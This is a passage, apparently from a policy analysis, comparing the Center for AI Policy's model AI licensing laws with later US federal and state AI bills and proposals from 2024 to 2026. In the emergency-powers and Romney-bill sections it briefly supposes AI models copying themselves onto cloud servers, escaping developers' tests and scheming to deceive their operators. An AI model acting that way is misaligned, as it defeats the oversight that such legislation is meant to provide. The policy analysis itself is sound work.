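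The 2025 edition moved the permit requirement to deployment, much later in a model's life, so a company that would have needed four permits under the 2024 act would have needed only one. This would have removed most of the waiting and repeat applications, but a developer could have trained a dangerous model and kept it on its own computers without an audit, unless the law counted internal use as deployment. Before deployment, the main protection would have been the security rules for data centres, which could have made a model harder to steal but would have done little about how its developer used it.

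### Chips, lawsuits and emergencies

Green-Lowe described the new chip rule as "very modest". Only wholesalers would have had to report, and a purchase of 1,000 chips would normally have shown up in their reports. A buyer could not have hidden the purchase by splitting it among several wholesalers if each of them sold at least 100 chips in total that quarter. But officials could have lost track of the chips once the first buyer resold them.

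The reports would have gone to government analysts who followed trends in AI hardware and software, and CAIP proposed special hiring rules so that the office could pay them better. Green-Lowe complained that the government had no list of the country's data centres. He argued that if it decided to halt AI development, it would first have to recruit experts and find the computers, which could take months. As in 2023, CAIP wanted the government to be able to order a pause, though it was not asking for one in 2025.

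The rewrite kept joint and several liability, but its liability rules were probably less strict than the 2024 act's. CAIP wrote of a "standard of care", and Green-Lowe spoke of holding developers responsible for "foreseeable" consequences. Both phrases belong to negligence law, whereas the 2024 act held developers liable even for misalignment that nobody could have foreseen.

The $1 billion minimum for private suits would have shut out many victims. A group that lost $900 million could have sued only under other laws, if any applied. Private suits also could not have punished near misses. CAIP partly made up for this by letting the federal government sue when a model created a major security risk, even if no one had yet lost $1 billion.

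Compensation was a sensible addition to the emergency powers. If a model copied itself onto a cloud company's servers, officials might have to shut down machines belonging to a firm that had done nothing wrong. Under the 2025 edition, that firm could have been paid for its losses, and the prospect of having to pay would have given officials a reason to keep their orders narrow. Green-Lowe defended the powers much as Mowshowitz had, arguing that without a plan the government might hesitate too long or overreact, for instance by nationalizing all advanced AI. He admitted that the powers would be useless against a disaster that ended almost at once, and unnecessary for one slow enough for ordinary legislation to handle.

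CAIP published the edition with a cost estimate, a section-by-section explainer and a policy brief. Claudia Wilson, a policy analyst who had worked for the OECD and Boston Consulting Group, was helping the group estimate the direct and indirect costs of compliance. Among the indirect costs, Congress probably worried most about losing time against China. Green-Lowe discussed a three-week delay for full testing, much shorter than the likely wait for permits under the 2024 act. He argued that stricter security would more than make up for the delay, because Chinese developers relied heavily on copying American work. His argument was a guess about two quantities that are hard to measure, and three weeks would be optimistic for any audit that found a serious problem.

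On its website, the Center for AI Policy called the 2025 rewrite ambitious by the standards of Congress but close to the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". It invited congressional offices to split off any part they liked and said it did not need the credit.

### The case for compulsory audits

Some AI developers already hired outside evaluators in 2025, but no federal law required them to. An evaluator that asked for more time or better access could lose the job. According to Green-Lowe, most evaluators received a preview or prototype that lacked some abilities of the final product, and they often had to rush. They might therefore find that a model couldn't help with bioweapons even though the released version could.

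A legal duty would have changed the bargaining between developers and auditors, because a developer that refused access would have had no audit and therefore no permit. A developer would also have gained little by choosing a lenient auditor, since the new Frontier AI Administration could have rejected the audit as inadequate or demanded more safeguards.

The 2025 edition also partly addressed Mowshowitz's complaint that the 2024 act gave companies several chances to win approval. Leaving aside appeals, a system had to satisfy both the auditor and the government. If each wrongly passed 10 percent of unsafe systems, and their errors were independent, only 1 percent of unsafe systems would have reached the market.

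That figure is too optimistic if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do in private audit markets. If a developer can hire three auditors in turn and submit only the most favourable report, the chance that at least one passes an unsafe system is 27 percent. If the government still catches nine out of ten of those systems, 2.7 percent of unsafe systems get through. If officials mostly trust the report, they will repeat the auditor's mistake, and that share rises towards 27 percent. Auditors may also become more lenient when they hope for repeat business.

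Environmental auditing offers some evidence on this point. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which the government would accredit the verifiers and assign some of the audits itself. CAIP could have added such a rule without changing the rest of its scheme.

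Random assignment helps only if an honest auditor knows what to measure. A pollution inspector can put an instrument in a chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model will help a terrorist or pursue goals of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found in its comments on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions the plan depended on mostly did not exist yet. CAIP's auditors would have faced the same difficulty a year earlier, since they had to certify that a system's safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe.

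The federal office was therefore the most important part of the 2025 edition, even though CAIP had made it smaller to please Republicans. The office would have needed expert staff to compare auditors' work and develop better tests, and without them it would have been approving reports it could not check. Later drafters have kept some public control over private assessors, and the federal bill of July 2026 would have a Commerce Department official license them, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

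### Ball's voluntary alternative

In the same month as CAIP's rewrite, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed giving private bodies an even larger role. He rejected both a central regulator, which he thought would adapt too slowly, and lawsuits over what customers do with a model. His scheme would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical credibility and are independent of the industry.
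2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer may choose a body, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit.
4. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm caused by people who misuse its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards or behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

Even with this protection, victims could sue if a model escaped from its developer's tests and started defrauding people. Laws on matters such as civil rights and consumer protection would still apply.

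Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks intelligence has even more possible uses than a phone line. A court would have no obvious way to limit which misuses a developer should have foreseen. He adds that victims receive only about half the money paid out in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and administration.

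CAIP wanted private auditors to control developers' access to the market, while Ball wanted them to protect careful developers from unpredictable lawsuits. Ball's scheme would need no permits and would let companies compare competing regulators, which could help reveal which methods work. But it could not stop a developer that stays outside it from releasing a dangerous model. Protection from lawsuits is most valuable to a rich company with a reputation to lose. A company that any serious judgment would bankrupt has little use for it, so the developers with the least reason to be careful might also gain the least by joining.

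Ball takes the danger of lax regulators seriously. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient body, and a badly supervised model from B causes great harm. The commission could revoke that body's licence, and both companies would lose their protection. That risk would give each company a reason to avoid a body that accepts careless clients.

Revoking a regulator's licence would work well for a small body with few clients. If most leading developers had gathered at one lenient regulator, though, revocation would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate, and the companies would know it. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and reserves it for serious misconduct. A commission that could also impose fines or suspend one client's protection could make more credible threats.

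He also recognizes that private regulators need staff from the industry they supervise. His possible remedies for conflicts of interest include making these staff sell their shares, keeping people with recent industry jobs off the regulators' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from AI companies. These measures resemble the conflict rules for officials in CAIP's 2024 act and could likewise shrink the supply of experts.

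The two plans were closer on what should trigger oversight. Ball argued that the law should regulate companies instead of individual models, which change almost weekly. CAIP had moved in that direction by exempting developers based on their spending. Ball was also willing to limit his proposed protection from lawsuits to harms below a set amount, such as $500 million in property damage. The largest disasters could then still lead to lawsuits, as they could under CAIP's edition.

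### What CAIP learned in 406 meetings

By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, according to Green-Lowe. It had also hosted 20 events and published 122 blog posts, with an average of about six full-time staff. But it had found no sponsor for either edition, and almost all the evidence of its influence comes from people who worked there.

Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. CAIP's 406 meetings over the nearly two years since June 2023 average a little over 50 a quarter. Congress has 535 voting members, and CAIP counted about 250 committees and subcommittees on top of that. The pace must have risen as CAIP hired lobbyists, but his claim is plausible only if a small fraction of offices had a staffer who mattered to AI policy.

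CAIP did learn something from the meetings about which proposals Congress would discuss. Talk of banning or pausing research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, drew "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. Congressional offices listened respectfully to proposals for mandatory security audits, and some invited CAIP to meet more senior staff. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enforce it, but he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring one about. He guessed that a ban by the United States alone would become thinkable only with protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

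This is useful evidence about congressional offices before mid-2025, though it comes from one group that had already decided to promote audits. Green-Lowe reported a better sign of interest: offices asked CAIP for proposals to add to defence and spending bills, and CAIP submitted fifteen. He also said that offices had accepted CAIP's edits to three other bills, which he did not name.

Staffers often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's ideas and whom CAIP represented. CAIP had few good answers at first because it had begun as four volunteers with no political experience. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. CAIP planned to return that autumn with hundreds of volunteers, including teachers and firefighters.

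Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the model law soon. He wanted a finished plan and trusted contacts to be ready in case a disaster pushed Congress to act, as Congress had done with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks and the Dodd-Frank banking law after the 2008 financial crisis. The strategy was reasonable, but its success was almost impossible to demonstrate before such a disaster. After CAIP closed, a former staff member wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact.

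### Why the money ran out

In May 2025 Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, and had roughly $150,000 left. Without new money it would have to lay off its ten employees at the end of the month. At least one reader gave $10,000.

In 2024, Green-Lowe wrote, several donors had given CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and finding good staff was harder than paying them. He hired on that basis and reached a full team in January 2025, but funding then fell by more than half. Eight funders turned CAIP down or did not reply, including Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety work. He still hoped for money from five others, but two of the most likely grants would not be announced or paid until June and the autumn.

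CAIP's legal form made it harder to find new funders. It was a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Gifts to such groups are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and company matching schemes cannot give to them. CAIP had started to set up a sister charity for the part of its work that qualified, but the tax authorities had not yet approved it.

The funders gave Green-Lowe only general reasons. Some had found more promising opportunities, some no longer believed that politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from others that CAIP was a poor investment. One reader of the appeal thought this should make outsiders wary, because large funders usually know more than the public and have little incentive to publish criticism, so a group that all of them reject may have faults that small donors cannot see.

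The former staff member's account supports part of that suspicion. People familiar with the funders told the staff member, who came to agree more, that CAIP's difficulties came mainly from its own shortcomings. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. But nobody the former staff member consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

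Green-Lowe rejected the funders' judgement. He said they had never given him a specific criticism that he could answer or learn from, and he doubted they had any consistent way to compare advocacy groups. He thought they had read far too much into Larsen's departure, and said Larsen had lost interest mostly for private reasons. He also argued that the field spent too much on research and too little on taking its results to Congress, with at least three researchers for every advocate in AI governance.

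The former staff member agreed about the imbalance and estimated that advocacy received less than 3 percent of the money spent on AI safety. The estimate is rough because funders do not publish all their grants. The former staff member also noted that funders had sensible reasons to be cautious, since a clumsy advocate can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades.

The account of CAIP's internal mistakes deserves more weight than either side's general arguments because it came from someone who admired the group and wanted a successor. It also makes the funders' decision easier to understand. But if the funders had concluded that CAIP was badly run, they could have told Green-Lowe while he still had time to fix the problems. The reasons they gave him didn't concern the model law's content, so the closure is poor evidence about the quality of either edition.

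CAIP closed soon after the appeal, within weeks of publishing its second model law. The former staff member knew of no other advocacy group then revising a complete legislative framework of that kind. One of their last tasks at CAIP was to collect its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a replacement.

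## Comparison with bills of 2024 and 2025

Two later Senate bills resemble CAIP's first model law in places. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have let a federal office keep dangerous models off the market. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make developers submit their largest models to federal testing.

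| Subject | RAAIA, 2024 | Romney bill, 2024 | Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A new agency | A new office in the Commerce Department | A testing programme in the Energy Department |
| Where oversight starts | 10²⁴ FLOP, with permits for high-concern systems | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| What a developer needs before release | A deployment permit | An evaluation and a notice to the office | Participation in the programme |
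| Can officials block a model they consider dangerous? | Yes, by refusing a permit | Yes, by prohibiting deployment | No |
| Who can change the threshold | The agency | Congress, on Commerce's advice | The Energy Department, if Congress approves |
| Heaviest penalty | 10 to 25 years in prison | Up to 10 years in prison | A fine of at least $1 million a day |

### What would count as influence

The best evidence that a bill borrowed from CAIP would be an acknowledgment, such as a sponsor's press release crediting the group. Shared wording is nearly as good, unless both texts copied the same earlier document. The next best evidence would be a provision so unusual that a later drafter is unlikely to have found it elsewhere.

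General similarity to the model law is weak evidence that a bill drew on it, because a senator in 2024 could have found licences, tiers and thresholds in proposals from the year before. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences for developing and deploying frontier models. Hawley and Blumenthal called for licences in their September framework. In October the Future of Life Institute (2023) matched levels of danger to government requirements such as registration and safety audits, with one level starting at 10²⁶ FLOP.

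Borrowing from the act would be easy to recognize in distinctive provisions such as the 80 percent benchmark score that halted training, the 20 percent clause for reissuing rejected rules, and the randomly chosen "AI Judges". Neither Senate bill contains any of these provisions, and neither repeats the act's tier definitions or the severability clause, which Mowshowitz quotes word for word.

This makes wholesale copying unlikely but doesn't rule out influence. Wording elsewhere in the act might match, and an advocate can change a senator's mind without supplying any of a bill's wording.

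### The bills CAIP edited

The most direct evidence of influence comes from CAIP itself. In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their bills. He said the edits would, for example, strengthen a safety office, keep safety officials financially independent, and place new powers in an agency able to use them. He said naming the offices would seriously breach Washington's norms, but all three belonged to fairly senior members with significant influence over AI policy. None of the bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

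The edits are consistent with the act. For example, CAIP had written strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency proposed in the act, and the edit on financial independence might have added a version of them to a real bill. But such rules are common in federal law, so even the full text of the edit might not show where it came from.

Nobody outside CAIP and the three offices can confirm the claim without knowing which bills it concerns. Offices often circulate drafts privately, so the public versions may not show what changed. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a group lobbied on but not the edits it requested. The offices could confirm or refute the claim, and the internal documents that CAIP's former staff member collected might also do so. Green-Lowe made the claim while asking for donations, which is a reason for some caution. However, he described modest changes to bills that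 failed, and he would probably have claimed more if he were inventing a success.

CAIP's public endorsements are easier to check. Green-Lowe counted about a dozen, and three sponsors quoted CAIP in their press releases. He said CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. These endorsements show that some offices valued CAIP's support, but not that CAIP wrote any part of the bills.

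### Where the Romney bill came from

Romney's co-sponsors were Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. Their press release, which Hassan's office published as *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, credits a framework the group had released earlier and does not mention CAIP.

Four of the five senators had released that framework on April 16, 2024, a week after CAIP formally released the act and 36 days after CAIP first put it online, so the senators could have borrowed from it. According to *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024), the framework covered the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. CAIP wanted permits for similar stages.

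However, the senators could have built their framework solely from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which their letter describes (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). The order already required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on large computing clusters, and on some training runs that foreign customers carried out through American cloud companies.

The bill defines a large data centre as a set of "physically co-located machines", while California's SB 1047, as quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, refers to machines "transitively connected" by a fast network. Both texts specify a network speed of 100 gigabits a second and a computing capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Biden's order contains both phrases and both numbers, so both sets of drafters probably copied part of it.

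The Romney bill's 90-day review has a different source, the reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to which its sponsors compared it. CFIUS examines foreign purchases of American companies. Under its statute, a 45-day review starts from "the date of the acceptance of written notice", and an investigation can add another 45 days. The Romney bill uses the same phrase to start its 90 days, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. CAIP's act gave permit panels 60 days.

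The closest match in wording with CAIP's act is probably "rubrics". The Romney bill would have had officials judge a model's safeguards using "standardized rubrics", and Mowshowitz uses the same word for the criteria by which CAIP's panels would have scored applications. But "rubric" is an ordinary word for a marking scheme, and the Romney rubrics covered only safeguards against weapons and cyber risks, with nothing like CAIP's score for reputation.

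### How the Romney bill would have worked

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. Its sponsors said that nobody had yet developed such a model. Grok-3 exceeded the threshold two months later.

A developer would have gone through these steps:

1. It runs an evaluation designed by the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which the sponsors called a "take-home test".
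2. It sends the results to the office with a notice that it wants to deploy the model.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. The office may prohibit deployment if the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks.
5. After a prohibition, the developer can request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days allowed for each.

The Romney bill would have let the office veto a model's deployment, but would not have required developers to get a licence first. Its sponsors promised a "presumption of approval", a phrase that is not in the bill but roughly describes how it would have worked, because deployment would have been illegal only after the office had prohibited a particular model. If the office had lacked the staff to open a review, a developer that had filed its results could have gone ahead, whereas under CAIP's act it would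 still have been waiting for a permit. The Romney bill did not expressly forbid release during a review, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

The bill also did not regulate training, apart from standards for security and for reducing weapons-related risks. It defined deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without a review. Another clause limited the bill to models "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this clause excluded models that nobody outside the company could use yet, even though the review was meant to happen at that stage. A court would probably have included models that the developer planned to offer to Americans.

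The Romney bill's hardware rules were much less demanding than CAIP's chip registry. Owners of the largest data centres would have reported only their names and locations, and chip sellers and cloud companies would have checked the identities of foreign customers. But the bill was more generous than CAIP on pay, exempting up to 50 employees from the government's usual pay rules without a ceiling like CAIP's.

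### The limit to weapons and cyber risks

The most important difference is which dangers officials could consider. The Romney bill barred the office from requiring tests "for risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks". CAIP's act also covered systems that might copy themselves, act autonomously or accelerate research dangerously.

A model that is good at hacking might fail a test under the Romney bill, and hacking is one of the skills it would need to escape from its developer. But the office could not have required a test of whether the model would try to escape. It could only have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and reported on them to Congress every two years.

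In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (May 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked the sponsors to include the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems as well as deliberate misuse. The sponsors kept the narrower scope in the Romney bill seven months later. Green-Lowe later criticized the bill for ignoring both misaligned AI and the danger that AI could upset the global balance of power. Any influence CAIP had on the bill did not extend to the subject CAIP cared about most.

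The penalties were lighter too. Someone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have faced at most ten years in prison, the low end of CAIP's range for felonies. A developer that never sent a notice would have faced only civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, because the office could not have prohibited a model it had not reviewed. CAIP's act had a similar flaw, since a developer that never applied for a permit risked a much shorter sentence than one that was refused a permit and went ahead anyway.

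A shared mistake can be good evidence of copying, but drafters could easily make this one independently by writing a penalty for defying an order and forgetting about people who avoid receiving the order.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) welcomed the bill the next day. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Green-Lowe wrote that it "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He did not claim any part in writing the bill. He also said an Assistant Secretary would lead the office, but the bill creates an Under Secretary. He may have been working from an earlier draft or made a mistake.

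The Romney bill could be one of the three that CAIP edited, since it dates from the right Congress and creates a safety office. But it has no conflict-of-interest rule for officials, so the edit on financial independence either went into another bill or was dropped. The bill lapsed two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill included loss of control, the risk that Romney's group had left out. Within 90 days of passage, the Energy Department would have to set up a programme to test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some of the tests would be classified. The testers would look for threats to infrastructure, use as a weapon, loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it.

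Some of these categories are very broad. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which covers a chatbot that ignores a word limit. The bill also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets, problems that CAIP had left out of its 2025 edition.

Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Under the bill, "no person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system" for commercial use without complying. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The duty begins when a company takes steps to start a training run, so it also covers models that the company never releases.

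Despite the ban, the bill does not create a permit system. If the testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, they would have to give the developer a formal report and recommend ways to contain the danger. A developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model the next day. A panel under CAIP's act could have refused permission, and Romney's office could have prohibited the release.

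Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because it combines compulsory disclosure with heavy fines. This description has some merit, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not specify how much information a developer must supply. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more, and the developer would risk a large fine by going ahead.

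The same review predicts that the programme would turn into active regulation, and Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a plan to do roughly that. Within 360 days of passage, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". The plan would also have to cover continuous monitoring of AI hardware and whether Congress should create a new agency.

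CAIP had already drafted versions of all these. But CAIP wanted Congress to create the permit system first and let the agency work out the details, while Hawley and Blumenthal want test results before Congress decides. Testing first makes Congress less likely to write bad rules into law, but it also means that officials could not stop a dangerous model in the meantime. Their programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

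### Planning for superintelligence

The Risk Evaluation Act defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have these three characteristics.

The programme would have to assess whether a superintelligent system is likely and propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill places this duty on the government and does not prohibit anyone from building such a system.

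This clause probably did not come from CAIP. The group's act regulated the most dangerous systems as a top tier of private developers' models, and Green-Lowe had cited nationalizing all advanced AI as an example of government overreaction. The two texts also differ on Congress's role. CAIP's act would have let the agency put an urgent rule into force at once, and Congress could have canceled it later. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a new definition of the covered systems would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it.

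The bill's wording has identifiable sources elsewhere:

- Its definition of "deploy" is almost identical to the one in the Romney bill, including the phrase "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to".
- It describes a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the same words from the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill that also carries Hawley's name.
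- It covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" the features of superintelligence. The Institute for Law & AI quotes nearly the same phrase from Biden's executive order.

The Risk Evaluation Act is therefore much more likely to be based on the Romney bill than on CAIP's act. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the Risk Evaluation Act after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

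### SB 1047 and the state disclosure laws

California's SB 1047 cannot have been based on the act, which came later. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). That was more than a month before CAIP put the act online and two months before the formal release. Wiener had announced his plans in a shorter bill the previous September. MultiState's *California's Focus on AI Development* points out that SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ threshold as Biden's order.

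SB 1047 never included a permit system, although later amendments could in theory have borrowed from CAIP. The bill relied on developers' own safety plans and on their liability if things went wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A year later, on the same day that Hawley introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, Newsom signed SB 53. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) traces the law to a state report of June 2025 that recommended more transparency and evidence-based policy. Large developers have to publish their approach to safety and report serious incidents, but they do not need a permit.

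New York made a similar choice in the RAISE Act. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the version the legislature passed, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceeded a compute threshold. Their developers had to write safety and security protocols aimed at preventing "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

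CAIP's 2025 edition also used $1 billion, as its minimum for private lawsuits. The shared figure is weak evidence of borrowing, because it is a round number and New York and California use it differently, to help define the disasters that developers must plan for.

### ControlAI's ban

Outside government, ControlAI kept the idea of licensing and added an explicit ban. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* cites commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, so it must be later than CAIP's act. The proposal would require licences for training, for large computing facilities, and for building applications on a licensed model. Applications substantially similar to approved ones would be approved automatically, which might have avoided some of the repeat reviews that CAIP's permits required.

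ControlAI's proposal would turn the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, into an independent regulator led by commissioners from both parties serving staggered terms. A new President could not normally replace all the commissioners at once, which partly answers Robins's worry that CAIP's act depended too heavily on the people at the top. But a commission can be slow, and the proposal gives the power to order shutdowns to a separate security board of experts.

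The regulator would enforce prohibitions even against models below the licensing thresholds. One is "No Superintelligent AIs", which ControlAI explains as a rule that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". Others bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, or from escaping their designated environments. In a version written for any country, ControlAI adds that the regulator could delete an offender's systems and pursue the developer criminally.

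CAIP's act did not ban superintelligence by name and left the agency to define the act's top tier. ControlAI would have Congress itself decide whether to ban superintelligence.

ControlAI's rule is hard to apply because a model can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the proposal does not say how many tasks count as "general". As worded, the ban on AI that improves AI could cover a coding assistant that helps engineers fix their training software. Congress could replace the first rule with the definition in the Risk Evaluation Act, but that definition requires all three characteristics, so a developer could argue that a system better than people at nearly everything was still legal because it could not modify itself.

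## Comparison with the federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the federal government required an AI company to get a licence before foreign nationals could use one of its models, although Congress had never passed a law for licensing AI. In June and July, members of Congress published three proposals for controlling frontier developers, but none of them would have required permits. A bill that would require approval before release followed in December.

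### The June restrictions

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model's skill at hacking alarmed officials who had dismissed such risks. Senior officials spoke of compulsory FDA-style approval before release, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). President Trump instead issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, which created a voluntary programme for testing frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

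Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice under export control law that a single firm needs a licence to export a particular item. Mills writes that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic therefore could not let foreign nationals use Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. An internet service cannot easily check every customer's nationality, and Bullock says that in practice the order forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

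Mills calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule for that purpose in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

Bullock objects that the government improvised the order from laws not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process, though he does not judge whether the order was wise. Export law exempts most such decisions from the usual court review, whereas CAIP's 2024 act included a right of appeal for companies.

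The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it, Transformer reported. It seems to have requested the delay through its informal process for vetting new models, which would have left OpenAI with no formal order to challenge.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft law, the Great American AI Act, in early June, before the order to Anthropic. Trahan wrote that Mythos had moved her to support it. The draft is 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and much of it concerns other matters, such as schools and jobs.

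Its frontier rules apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The larger ones would also publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every six months, a government-licensed private body called an independent verification organization (IVO) would check whether each large developer was following the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes this as a middle ground between self-assessment and direct government review.

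The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the IVOs. The draft would move CAISI out of the standards institute and authorize $100 million a year for it. These changes would address some of the weaknesses Transformer had criticized.

Bullock called this the best federal framework yet proposed, but found two serious gaps. A developer might satisfy the law by hiring an IVO and opening its records, even if it ignored the IVO's advice. The whistleblower section protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, whereas CAIP's 2024 draft also covered those who raised concerns.

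Bullock's main objection was that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He expected courts to apply this to any law that companies could obey only by changing how they trained a model. It would probably cover Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as frontier safety laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) confirms that it would also override California's law on disclosing training data. Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block stronger state laws that might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

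The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Trahan then moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the previous one.

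| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register; report risks from internal use |
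| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

A company enters an upper tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Unless it belonged to a larger group, a laboratory that spent $10 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would need neither a safety framework nor an IVO. CAIP's 2025 edition, which counted only training costs, would have covered it.

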